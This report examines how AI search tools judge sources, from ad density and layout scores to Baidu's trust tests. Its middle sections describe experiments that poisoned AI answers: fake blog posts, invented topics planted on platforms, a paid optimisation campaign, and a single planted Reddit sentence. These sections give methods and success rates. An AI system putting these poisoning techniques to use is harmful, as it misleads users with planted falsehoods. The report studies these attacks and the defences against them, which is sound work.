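Someone who opens a cited page to check an answer may find the text broken up by advertisements or covered by a pop-up. The best-known attempt to define excessive advertising is the Better Ads Standards, a list of 23 kinds of advertisement that the Coalition for Better Ads considers unacceptable. Trade associations and companies, including Google and Facebook, founded the Coalition in 2016, when ad blockers had begun to threaten their income. Most of the 23 are formats, such as pop-ups and videos that play automatically with sound, but the list also limits advertisements on phones to 30% of the height of the main content.

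### How the Coalition chose its limits

The marketing news site PPC Land describes the Coalition's survey method in its overview, *Coalition for Better Ads*. Paid participants read articles on four simulated pages, three with different kinds of advertisement and one with none. They rated each page for qualities such as annoyance and distraction, and ranked the pages against each other. The Coalition combined the answers into one ranking of dozens of advertisement types. It also measured how closely annoyance correlated with people's stated likelihood of installing an ad blocker, and used both results to set the cut-off.

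The first round surveyed more than 25,000 people in North America and Europe about 55 kinds of advertisement on computers and 49 on phones, according to IAB Europe's *Coalition for Better Ads*, a page from an advertising trade association. Later rounds brought the total above 150,000. Participants reported how irritating they found the advertisements and what they expected to do about it. The Coalition didn't test whether they could still find a fact on the page, so the surveys don't establish 30% as the point where checking a source becomes difficult.

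The list also leaves out some clutter. The Coalition for Better Ads' *Better Ads Standards* defines an advertisement as promotional content that appears because of a commercial transaction with a third party. That definition would exclude cookie notices and a site's invitations to join its own newsletter, although readers have to close both. SourceBench's layout scale is stricter because any pop-up that needs closing lowers the score.

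### Calculating ad density

The formula uses heights, not areas:

ad density = combined height of the advertisements / height of the main content

If an article is 4,000 pixels tall and contains 1,400 pixels of advertisements, its ad density is 1,400 / 4,000 = 35%, which is over the 30% limit for phones. The publisher could remove one 300-pixel advertisement, which would reduce the density to 1,100 / 3,700 = 29.7%. It could also keep every advertisement and add 667 pixels of text, since 1,400 / 4,667 is just under 30%. Padding an article therefore improves its density score, even though it makes the page harder to check.

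The main content excludes headers, footers, menus and lists of related articles. Advertisements in side columns count, but those below the article don't. A "sticky" advertisement, which stays on the screen while the reader scrolls, counts once. Video advertisements don't count if they play before or during a video relevant to the page. Google's *About mobile ad experiences*, which gives the company's interpretation of the standard, also excludes readers' comments from the content. It counts a block of recommended links as an advertisement if any link leads to another site.

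On computers, the limit is 50%, or 30% if the page has a sticky video advertisement, which stays on screen as the reader scrolls. So the 35% page would pass on a computer unless it had a sticky video advertisement. The Coalition announced both limits in January 2026, after research with more than 55,000 people in six countries.

These rules still leave room for disagreement about how to add the heights. CNC runs the Czech news sites Blesk and e15, and *Measurement Methodology*, a page from its monitoring tool, calculates the density of one e15 article in three ways.

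| Way of adding the heights | Height of advertisements | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Every advertisement separately, including those that frame the page | 5,810 pixels | 79.8% |
| Each position once, without the frame | 4,310 pixels | 59.2% |
| Advertisements that sit side by side merged into one height | 3,694 pixels | 50.7% |

The article fails the 50% limit under every method, but a page with slightly fewer ads would pass or fail depending on the method used. CNC's regular reports use the third method, which gives the lowest figure. The Coalition's wording, "summing the heights of all ads", seems closer to the first.

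A density figure is also an average over the whole article, so it can be low even when an advertisement fills most of the first screen. On a phone screen 844 pixels tall, a 600-pixel advertisement at the top fills 71% of what the reader first sees, but only 15% of a 4,000-pixel article. A very long page can have more advertising and a lower density. Blesk's homepage has 1,112 pixels of advertisements in 22,997 pixels of content, a density of 4.8%.

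Google also offers site owners an automatic check with a 30% limit, but it divides by the height of the page instead of the main content. Google's *Viewport ad density* explains that the check measures the page down to one screen below the last advertisement. If our article's last advertisement is at the very end and comments follow, the check divides 1,400 by about 4,844 and gets 29%, which passes. Anyone who scores pages by ad density therefore has to state the denominator.

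Google's Chrome browser enforces the standards. It samples a site's pages, gives a failing site 30 days to fix them, and then removes all the site's advertisements, including the acceptable ones. In 2019, Google said it was filtering fewer than 1% of the sites it had reviewed, according to PPC Land. If that is still roughly true, passing Chrome's review does little to distinguish a page, because nearly every site passes. It is unclear whether Chrome enforces the new limits for computers.

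Advertisement density distinguishes pages more finely than a pass or fail result, and it may soon be easier to look up. In September 2026, Google began testing measurements of the number, density and weight of advertisements in its public data on how pages perform for Chrome users, according to *Google Adds Ad Metrics Now In The Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX)* (Schwartz, 2026). Weight is the data and processing power that the advertisements use. *Google debuts 'ad detection tool,' letting marketers better assess ad experiences* (Shields, 2026) describes the tool as an aid for companies that buy and sell advertising, but a search system could use the same figures to compare sources without measuring each page itself.

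### What a judge can tell from text

Jin and colleagues give SourceBench's layout judge a page's extracted text, which doesn't show the height of an advertisement. They ask the judge to apply a scale that mentions pop-ups, auto-playing video and overlays, which don't appear in text either. Their prompt suggests substitutes, such as "ADVERTISEMENT" labels, broken-up sentences and repeated affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales.

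In one worked example, a laptop guide from the technology site PCMag gets a 2 for frequent "ADVERTISEMENT" labels, leftover text from video players and more than 20 sales links such as "GET IT NOW". The page may well be cluttered, but the explanation doesn't mention a pop-up or fake articles, the features reserved for a 2 on the scale. A page about yoga on the health site Healthgrades also gets a 2, partly because "Find a Doctor" and "Sign In" appear repeatedly. In a browser, these could be ordinary, unobtrusive menu items.

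This approach can penalise sites for labelling their advertisements, because the judge can find labelled advertisements but not those disguised as articles. A page hidden behind an overlay could even earn a 5 if the overlay leaves no trace in the text.

The judge's layout scores differed from human scores by 0.46 points on average, which is fairly good. However, Jin and colleagues write that their graders scored "scraped pages", so the graders may also have seen text without the layout. The researchers also used the same 45 pages to choose the judge's worked examples, so its error would probably be larger on new pages. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise clutter in a browser, though it may still be right about PCMag.

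### Scoring from page code and from screenshots

Researchers tried to score layout automatically long before they could use a language model to do it. *Learning Visual Features from Snapshots for Web Search* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes several systems that worked from a page's code. One used six features, including animations, logos and the presence of advertising. Another extracted about 100, including the number of lists and colours.

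A page's code contains more information about layout than its extracted text does, but advertisements often load only after the page has opened. A program that reads the original code may find the instruction to fetch an advertisement but not the advertisement's size. CNC's monitor therefore runs the page in a browser. It accepts the cookie notice, finds the main content, scrolls down one screen at a time and waits three seconds at each stop for advertisements to appear. It recognises them with more than 36 patterns that match the code of known advertising networks, and records their positions.

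Measuring a page this way is slow. Blesk's homepage took 23 screens, so the waiting alone came to 69 seconds. A system can't do this for every candidate page while someone waits for an answer, though it could measure frequently cited pages in advance. The figure would still be approximate, because the same page can show different advertisements to different visitors, and the monitor misses any network whose code it doesn't recognise.

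A screenshot is closer to what a person sees. Fan and colleagues used screenshots of whole pages to improve search rankings. Their system cuts each screenshot into horizontal strips of equal height, and a neural network for images extracts visual features from each strip. A second network processes the strips from top to bottom, imitating the way people tend to scan a page. The system combines the result with conventional signals, such as how often the search words appear, to score the page's relevance. Another version highlights the search words in the screenshot, so the system can distinguish a match in the title from one in an advertisement.

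The visual features improved the rankings on two standard test collections. But the system learned to predict relevance, so the improvement doesn't show that it could identify unreliable pages, or even cluttered ones. A current model that accepts images could apply SourceBench's layout scale to a screenshot without special training, and would detect an overlay that the text-only judge misses.

| What the program examines | What it can detect | What it misses |
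|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Advertisement labels, sales links, broken-up sentences | Size, position, pop-ups, video |
| Original page code | Links, images, requests to advertising networks | The final size of advertisements that load later |
| Page running in a browser | Height and position of each advertisement, pop-ups, video | Advertisements it doesn't recognise |
| Single screenshot | How much of the text is covered or crowded out | Sound, movement, anything that appears later |

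The running page is the best choice for measuring ad density because the formula needs exact heights. A few screenshots taken while scrolling may be enough to judge whether a reader can reach the text, and they would also show newsletter pop-ups and cookie notices.

### Does clutter predict unreliable content?

People treat appearance as a sign of credibility. Fan and colleagues cite research by B.J. Fogg's group in which 2,684 people compared the credibility of two live websites. The participants mentioned the "design look" of the site more than anything else in their comments. An earlier survey by the same group found that people considered a site less credible if its purpose was obviously commercial.

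This research measured people's impressions of websites, but a tidy site can still be wrong. The students who mistakenly preferred the American College of Pediatricians to the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics did so partly because the College's site looked professional. A layout score based on people's impressions would repeat their mistake.

Jin and colleagues make the stronger claim that high ad density and complicated page code go with lower quality, but their paper has a question mark where the supporting citation should be. Their own results are mixed. Across the twelve systems they ranked, the correlation between average scores for layout and factual accuracy is 0.66, but it drops to 0.24 without GPT-5, which came first on both. With eleven systems, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. These are also averages for whole systems, so they can't show whether the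 cluttered pages were the inaccurate ones.

For shopping questions, however, Jin and colleagues report that the pages with the worst layouts scored very well for factual accuracy. The worked examples fit this pattern. A laptop review gets a 5 for accuracy because its publisher tested the laptops in a laboratory, and the example for the yoga question gets a 5 for both author and ownership.

Layout depends heavily on how a site earns its money. A tax office has no reason to sell advertising, but a newspaper or a laptop reviewer may need it to pay for reporting and testing. Content farms also need it, and publish cheap articles to carry it, so ad density alone doesn't distinguish these commercial sites. Extreme clutter may be a useful warning even though moderate clutter isn't, since a publisher with a reputation to protect has more to lose by driving readers away. Testing this would require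 fact-checking pages on similar subjects, from sites with the same source of income, that carry different amounts of advertising.

### How often people open the cited page

Until there is such evidence, the best reason to score layout is to help people check sources, which few seem to do. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

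The 1% figure covers every kind of question, including those most people don't need to verify, such as a film's running time. People with medical or legal questions may check far more often. Google's summaries have also changed since then, and users of ChatGPT or a research tool may behave differently. Still, if the figure is roughly right for other systems, a good layout directly helps only a small minority of the people who read an answer.

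Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random. Those who checked the links trusted the answers less, perhaps because the links disappointed them, or because people who were already doubtful were more likely to check.

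A link can reassure readers who never open it, but those who do open it are better placed to find a mistake. If an overlay makes them give up, they can't make that check. This is a good reason to measure layout, but a poor reason to combine it with measures of reliability. In SourceBench's formula, raising PCMag's layout score from 2 to 5 would add 6.3 points out of 100, more than GPT-5's lead over the second-ranked system, even if the text of the review stayed the same.

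A system could instead use layout at the end, when choosing which page to cite. If two pages support the same statement equally well, the model could link to the one that is easier to read. It could still use the cluttered page in its answer, and could cite it if no other page had the information.

### Models that read text and agents that see the page

Clutter matters much less to a model that receives extracted text. Extraction discards images, so banners disappear, but promotional text inside the article can survive, as the labels and sales links on the PCMag page did, and so can blocks of recommended articles. This leftover text takes up space in the prompt, and a model could mistake a sponsored paragraph for the reviewer's opinion. If the site withholds the article until the visitor responds to a notice, extraction can return the notice instead of the article.

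For a text-reading model, a useful layout measure would therefore be the share of the extracted text that belongs to the article. Ad density is a poor substitute because a page with 35% advertising could still produce clean text if all its advertisements were images, and sales links could fill the text of a page that has no banners.

Some AI agents operate a browser from screenshots, so they face many of the same obstacles as a person. They have to close a pop-up to read the text behind it, and they may click a badly placed advertisement by mistake. On a phone screen 844 pixels high, an agent needs five screenshots to read a 4,000-pixel article. If a sticky advertisement covers 30% of the screen, only 591 pixels of text are visible at a time and the agent needs seven. An agent that can also read the page's code could avoid most of these problems by extracting the text, but it would still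 have to deal with a notice that blocks the article from loading.

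## Search-optimised pages in AI answers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a Claude feature in which one model plans the research and several others search in parallel. Testers noticed that early versions consistently chose search-optimised content farms over authoritative sources that ranked lower in the search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

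Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the models' prompts, which it says "helped resolve this issue". It gives no before-and-after figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also uses an LLM judge that checks, among other things, whether an answer relied on primary sources. But it was human testers who noticed the content farms, and Anthropic cites this as an example of what automated evaluation misses.

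### The growth of content farms

Content farms have multiplied since then. In *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, an article for the news site Axios, Flynn and Fischer (2026) cite figures from DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising. Monthly ad requests from low-quality AI-generated pages rose about 4.5-fold, from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, with four times the traffic.

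A page sends one ad request for each advertising space it has to fill, so the total can grow without any new readers. Flynn and Fischer describe the sites as "domains with low-quality AI-generated content", but don't explain how DoubleVerify decides that content is low-quality or that AI wrote it. Better detection could account for some of the growth, though probably not all of a fivefold rise. The figures also measure websites and their advertising, not how often AI answers cite these pages.

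Some of these sites look respectable. In June 2026 the technology blog Techdirt described News-USA Today, which calls itself "an independent news publisher" and has a name easily confused with *USA Today*. Within two months, the site had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An author check wouldn't have found them, because they were cited as sources and not as writers.

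### A hot dog championship that never took place

A single article on a personal website can mislead an AI system. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain heard that influencing AI answers could be as easy as publishing a blog post. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he tested this by publishing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, which has few visitors. The article ranked him first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota as evidence.

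Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a web page with a false claim that took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

The test was informal, and its subject made success likely. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show almost no searches for the topic. There was probably no other page on it, so the models could only use Germain's article or reply that they had no good source.

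*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation more systematically. A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable material. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, published one page on each of 56 data voids and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page or its content appeared in 31% of the tests. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted content included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

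The website had a larger effect on the success rate, which was 42.3% on older sites and on new ones that search engines had already indexed. The rate must have been much lower on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own. Search engines therefore already give some protection against false pages on unknown sites, but this doesn't help when the page is on an established site.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

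Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested pages of this kind in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They first put 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recorded which websites the tools cited. They then published invented material on nine large platforms, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese site Sohu, that the tools often cite and where ordinary users can post.

One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary technique for rocket fuel tanks that supposedly reduced a fault by 94.7%. Another was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the team added an invented report. The last was an ergonomic keyboard that doesn't exist. Every post contained made-up names and numbers that appeared nowhere else, so the researchers could recognise them in an answer even if it didn't link to the post.

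They published 27 articles, one per topic on each platform, and questioned all ten tools daily for a week in April 2026.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% (129 of 205) | 32.2% (66 of 205) |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 3.5% (3 of 85) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% (31 of 85) | 4.7% (4 of 85) |

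The percentages include only the tools that cited a post, starting from the day each first did so. They therefore describe what happens once a tool has found a post. Across all 1,004 answers on the three topics, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

A tool can also cite a page without presenting its claims as true. Perplexity cited the posts about the protocol in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the invented details. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers presented the claims as true or warned about them.

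The debate did poorly, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the many existing pages on it diluted the effect of their own pages. This can't be the whole explanation, because only three tools cited the keyboard, which was as new to the web as the protocol. But the keyboard questions were about which keyboard to buy, so pages about real keyboards could compete. The three topics differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

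A follow-up with ten more invented topics somewhat supports the idea that real products compete. The team published three posts on each topic, using the platforms that had worked best the first time. For nine of the ten topics, at least one tool cited or repeated the posts, and 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a post. The three physical products, a smart-home device, a toy and a scented storage box, had the lowest citation rates. No tool cited or repeated the posts about the storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name. A photography project had the highest citation rate, at 58.1% of answers.

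DeepSeek's tool never cited the posts in either experiment. Alibaba's Qwen cited posts on two of the three original topics, but not those on the protocol. The choice of website also made a large difference. In a separate test on remote travel destinations, a single article on a frequently cited platform appeared in an answer, while 40 articles on the researchers' new website were not cited within a week.

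These experiments share a weakness with Germain's. Almost all of their subjects were invented or obscure, so no authoritative page contradicted the false ones. Search Engine Journal made the same objection to a test in which the marketing software company Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei and published conflicting accounts of it. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* explains the critic's argument that a brand without a history has no established facts, so the models had no reason to favour its official website over a blog post. The experiments are therefore good evidence about new terms, small businesses and minor products, but weak evidence that someone could change what AI tools say about a well-documented subject such as aspirin.

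A new health product is more like the protocol than like aspirin, though. Companies already sell this kind of exposure, which marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Liu and colleagues paid one such company $14 to publicise a made-up imaging technique. Within half an hour the company had published 13 posts on five platforms, and an hour later the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up details from it. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

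### One sentence on someone else's page

Someone can also plant text on an existing page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied AI research systems, which search many times and write a long report. They ran 176 questions through three open systems, grouping the questions by subject, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages also kept reappearing, and one system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

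To avoid putting false material on the live web, the researchers changed the search results before each system received them. They added a sentence of about 13 words to the extract from one frequently retrieved page. In one example, the sentence recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the system's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

Co-STORM, the most easily influenced of the three systems, retrieved the altered extract in 60.6% of runs. Of the reports from those runs, 50.6% named the invented product or business, which is 30.7% of all reports. No report from the other runs named it.

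This simulation assumes that a search engine's short extract would include the planted sentence, which isn't certain for a comment deep in a long discussion. The researchers therefore also added text to the end of complete Reddit discussions, where it made up at most 4% of the words. When the systems retrieved these discussions, 30% to 53% of the reports still named the invented item.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may be less influenced by such pages. Commercial systems also differ in how much they rely on them. On the same questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's research reports but 0.4% in OpenAI's.

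### Which scores would have caught these pages

The table uses SourceBench's definitions to score pages from each incident and two good sources of the type that Anthropic's models had passed over. The scores are estimates, and the layout scores are mostly guesses.

| Page | Freshness | Author | Domain | Layout | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-farm article from last week, by "Team" | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
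| 2015 paper on a university site | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Specialist's undated personal blog | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Germain's hot dog article | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Post about the Cactus Gravity Protocol | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Active Reddit discussion with a planted comment | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

The scores would have helped Anthropic. The content farm scores better on freshness, but its lower scores for domain authority and layout more than offset this, as long as the judge recognises what sort of site it is. The planted pages, however, score as well as the good sources.

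Freshness scores don't help against any of them, because planted material is usually new and publishers can redate old pages. On Reddit, a planted comment could make an old discussion look more current.

Author accountability fails on Germain's article because, unusually, he is a real technology journalist with a long public record. A program that looked him up on other sites would confirm everything except the claim about hot dogs. The score is more useful against posts from unknown accounts, but using it to exclude them would also exclude most honest forum contributors.

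Domain authority is a poor measure for posts on platforms because every post on YouTube or Reddit gets a 5 for the company's long-established brand, and the judge would presumably score posts on Sohu the same way. A better rule would treat these companies as hosts and score the account that wrote the post. This might have exposed the $14 campaign, because its accounts had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. Someone could still get past this rule by using an account with a more convincing history.

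Excluding the platforms would remove much of what AI tools now cite. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, ordinary users could publish on eight of the ten sites that each tool cited most. Half of their questions were requests for product advice or opinions, so the share would probably be lower for law or medicine. Citation counts are also a poor measure of a platform's authority. Doubao, for example, took 25.9% of its citations from sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, over 13 times those sites' share of citations in other tools' answers.

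Scoring layout is unlikely to identify a planted post, because clear organisation is part of the optimisation. The posts in the Fudan experiments had short paragraphs and subheadings. Guerra and colleagues found that references, statistics and safety advice made a page more likely to appear in an answer, and a careful writer would include all three.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues invented a disease and described it in fake scientific papers, which they filled with obvious signs that the work wasn't real. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots presented the disease as genuine, and some scientists cited the papers. A careful reader could have spotted the hoax from the text alone, but none of the four scores measures whether a text makes sense.

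SourceBench has a separate scale for factual accuracy, but its judge runs no searches, although a single search for the championship would be more informative than all of the page's scores. If the judge gave Germain's article a 3 for a plausible claim without evidence, a 5 for relevance, a 3 for objectivity and a 4 for ownership, the page's weighted score would be 81.1 out of 100, above the average of 79.9 for pages from Google Search.

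A system that confirms a claim by counting the pages that agree with it could mistake a campaign for a consensus. The $14 purchase produced 13 agreeing posts on five platforms, all from one company. *GEOHunter* (2026), which investigated a network of this kind in China, describes it as standard practice to coordinate placement on the platforms that each AI tool reads. It is more useful to count the independent publishers that support a claim, but the posts may not reveal that they have the same origin.

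### Google's policy and why it is hard to enforce

In June, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. The policies don't bind OpenAI or ByteDance, but they could still improve other companies' answers when their tools use Google's results, as the three open research systems did.

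A spam policy works best when Google can remove or demote a whole page or site, as it could with a content farm or Germain's article. Demoting a Reddit discussion because of one spam comment would also hide the honest advice around it, so enforcement there depends on finding the comment.

Reddit's moderators and systems are in a better position to do this, but they also struggle to tell a planted recommendation from a real one. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang points out that people do post about good restaurants, and that a moderator can't forbid such a comment just because it might mislead a language model. Reddit replied that it has removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. That check may stop bots, but not a person paid to write one sentence. The subreddit r/biohackers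 banned all discussion of peptides because promotional posts had become overwhelming, which also stopped members from asking honest questions.

The Cornell Tech researchers also tested defences inside the AI system. Removing all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Automatic checks for unusual text, in either the retrieved pages or the finished report, didn't reliably find the planted material, which is unsurprising when the planted text is one ordinary sentence. Filters that judge only a page's content may also no longer catch AI-written spam in general, according to Montti (2026) in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*.

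Another approach is to detect optimised writing. *GEO-Flag* (2026) trains and tests detectors for this, partly on 281 pairs of optimised and ordinary pages. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a page is accurate, because a hospital may optimise an accurate page and a hoaxer may publish a false one without optimising it.

Liu and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many posts, such as nearly identical text on several platforms, or accounts that suddenly change subject. They haven't tested how many campaigns this would find or how many honest users it would wrongly flag. The patterns are also hard for any one company to see, since the platforms hold the account records and the AI companies know which posts their tools cite. Speed is also a problem, since Doubao went on citing the protocol posts for the remaining four days of the experiment after the team deleted its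 articles at 11 days.

Court rulings may give AI companies a stronger reason to act. A Munich court found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making. Google had argued that it warns users about possible errors and that users can check the sources. It says the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that it uses mistakes to improve its systems.

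An AI system can also limit the damage without proving that anyone intended to deceive. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a method in which the model labels every source as usable, suspicious or excluded before it writes. It may use a suspicious source only when the better ones aren't enough. Germain's article could reasonably be labelled suspicious, and the model could then add that the only evidence for his title is a page on his own website.

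## Baidu's AI search: from page signals to reliable content

Baidu's AI search, which Zhong and colleagues described in September 2026, tests pages before its language model reads them. A page has to come from a suitable source, describe a situation that still applies, and make claims that other evidence supports. The system drops any page that fails even one test. These tests replace three signals that Baidu uses to rank links for people: authority, freshness and quality of presentation.

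### The older formula

For an ordinary search, Baidu estimates how well each page will satisfy the user:

S(q, d) = Φ(R, A, T, Q)

Here q is the query and d is the page.

- R is relevance.
- A is authority, a level that depends only on the type of site: 3 for government sites, 2 for company sites, 1 for verified individuals and 0 for other individuals.
- T is freshness, which compares the page's publication date with how recent a result the query needs.
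- Q is quality, meaning how clearly the page organises and presents its content.

Φ is a trained model that combines the four signals and adjusts their weights to the query. Authority can count for more when someone wants official information, and freshness when events are changing quickly. This is more flexible than SourceBench's fixed weights, but a site's authority level stays the same whatever the question is about.

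As Zhong and colleagues argue, these signals help a person choose between links but don't establish that a model can safely use a page's content. Publication dates, for example, can mislead because a new article may repeat a cancelled policy and an old policy document may still be in force.

They find a similar problem with relevance. A post in which someone guesses the actor Donnie Yen's height closely matches a question about his height, but gives a model almost no useful information for answering it. A company's quarterly report can help answer a question about its future share price even if it never mentions that price. Baidu's AI search therefore ranks pages first by how much they would contribute to the answer, and then applies the trust tests.

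### Source trust and the ibuprofen question

A page passes the source test in one of two ways:

source trust = 1 if A ≥ 2, or if D = full and P = 1; otherwise 0

D is the match between the question's field and the page's field, and can be full, partial or absent. The system sorts questions into 29 fields. P is 1 if the page's producer has a reliable profile and 0 if not.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of someone asking how often they can take ibuprofen. Beijing's health commission and a physician are both suitable sources, but the older formula gives the physician a lower level. The table applies the new rule to both, assuming that the physician is a verified individual whose profile passes. The phone reviewer and the sportswear company are invented examples that show the rest of the rule.

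| Page about ibuprofen | Site level (A) | Field match (D) | Producer profile (P) | Source trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Municipal Health Commission | 3 | not needed | not needed | 1 |
| Physician's own page | 1 | full | 1 | 1 |
| Phone reviewer's page | 1 | absent | 1 | 0 |
| Sportswear company's page | 2 | not needed | not needed | 1 |

This helps with the neurologist's personal website, which a list of permitted sites would exclude, but not with the sportswear company. Zhong and colleagues criticise fixed site levels for ignoring the subject of the question, but their own rule ignores it for every government and company site. A company that sells painkillers would also pass, although it has an interest in the answer. If the user explicitly asks for an official source, only official sites can pass, so the neurologist's website fails.

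The profile check uses the producer's identity, credentials and publishing history, as well as the size and engagement of the audience. In another example, someone asks whether the iPhone 16 Pro is worth buying, and the system accepts a page by a reviewer with more than 100 million followers and a long record of reviewing phones. The record is a good reason to accept the page, but the follower count is a weaker one, since people also follow reviewers for entertainment. The paper doesn't give the weight of each signal or explain how Baidu trained the profile check, so it's unclear how much popularity matters.

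Research on Chinese health videos offers some evidence about both halves of the rule. Hu, Cheng and Zhu (2026), in *Reliability and quality of hypothyroidism videos on TikTok and Bilibili*, rated 270 videos. Those by endocrinologists and thyroid surgeons were the best, but those by doctors from other specialties didn't score significantly higher than those by patients and other lay users. Likes, comments and shares did not correlate significantly with quality.

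Follower counts track quality slightly better. In *Stratified and combined analysis of the quality of lumbar spinal stenosis–related videos*, they had a correlation of 0.13 with overall quality and 0.24 with a score based on the *JAMA* benchmarks. *Short-video platforms as sources of atherosclerosis information* also found better videos on accounts with more followers. Audience size may therefore be somewhat informative, but it looks like a poor substitute for the right specialty. Baidu uses only 29 fields for the whole web, so a "full" match may often mean only that a doctor is answering a medical question.

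### A date for the content and an expiry date for the question

The time test compares two dates:

time trust = 1 if t_content > t_expiry; otherwise 0

The content time is the time of the situation that the page describes. The expiry date is the cutoff for a given query, and information from before that date is too old for it.

Suppose someone asks on August 30, 2026 who Luckin Coffee's spokesperson is. An article published 16 days earlier announces that the company has signed the freestyle skier Eileen Gu, but its content dates from 2021 and the deal is over. An announcement from August 12, 2024 names the actress Liu Yifei, who still has the role. The older formula favours the article about Gu because it was published more recently. With an expiry date of, say, January 1, 2024, that article fails because its content is too old, and the one about Liu passes.

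To find the content time, a language model looks for dates in the text and, if they are missing or contradictory, searches the web for more evidence within a fixed budget. Baidu trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding estimates close to the true date and sensible use of searches. The model has to distinguish the content's own date from the dates of updates, reposts, quotations and past events. So far it gives a single day and can't recover a full period of validity or the chain of versions, which were the most useful information in the tests on law and software.

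Another language model proposes the expiry date. For queries where outdated information is a risk, it examines the top results, their publication dates and their authority. If its answer is uncertain, it reviews its reasoning, and a person decides any unresolved cases. Baidu stores the approved dates for reuse, but a stored date can go out of date. If Luckin replaces Liu tomorrow, the 2024 announcement will keep passing until Baidu updates the entry.

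An expiry date also can't exclude content that is too recent for the question. For the question about French corporate tax in 2018, any expiry date that admits the page with the old rate also admits the later page with today's rate. The test therefore works for questions about the present, which are probably the majority, but not for questions about the past.

Baidu had already tried expiry dates in its ordinary search engine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Dynamic Content Expiration Prediction in Web Search*, give two examples of why one time limit can't suit every query. A two-day-old report on a fire in Hong Kong may be useless if the fire is out, while a document on traffic regulations can stay valid for years. After proposing an expiry date, the model works backwards to check it against the evidence. If sources support different dates, the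 model gives more weight to the more authoritative and relevant sources.

In a 14-day live test, with 5% of Baidu's traffic in each group, the median age of the top four results fell by 6.9% overall and by 12.8% for queries that need fresh information. Clicks rose by 0.41%. The fall in age shows that the system now ranks newer pages higher, but it doesn't show that the pages it demoted had expired.

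People also compared the old and new rankings without knowing which was which. For time-sensitive queries, they preferred the new ranking six times and the old one once. The published percentages imply about 200 such queries, so about 193 were ties. Chen and colleagues describe all their results as statistically significant, but a simple test on six wins and one loss gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant. The result for rare queries, 12 wins to 2, is stronger.

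### Checking claims instead of presentation

Claim checking replaces the assessment of presentation quality. The system splits the relevant part of a page into separate factual claims, searches for evidence on each, and labels each one corroborated, contradicted or unresolved.

claim trust = 1 if every checkable claim that would contribute to the answer is corroborated; otherwise 0

The physician's advice on ibuprofen would therefore need support from other evidence, however clearly the page presents it. If a page has no checkable claims, as when someone describes how a phone feels in the hand, the test doesn't apply. The final decision takes the lowest of the three results:

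page trust = min(source trust, time trust, claim trust)

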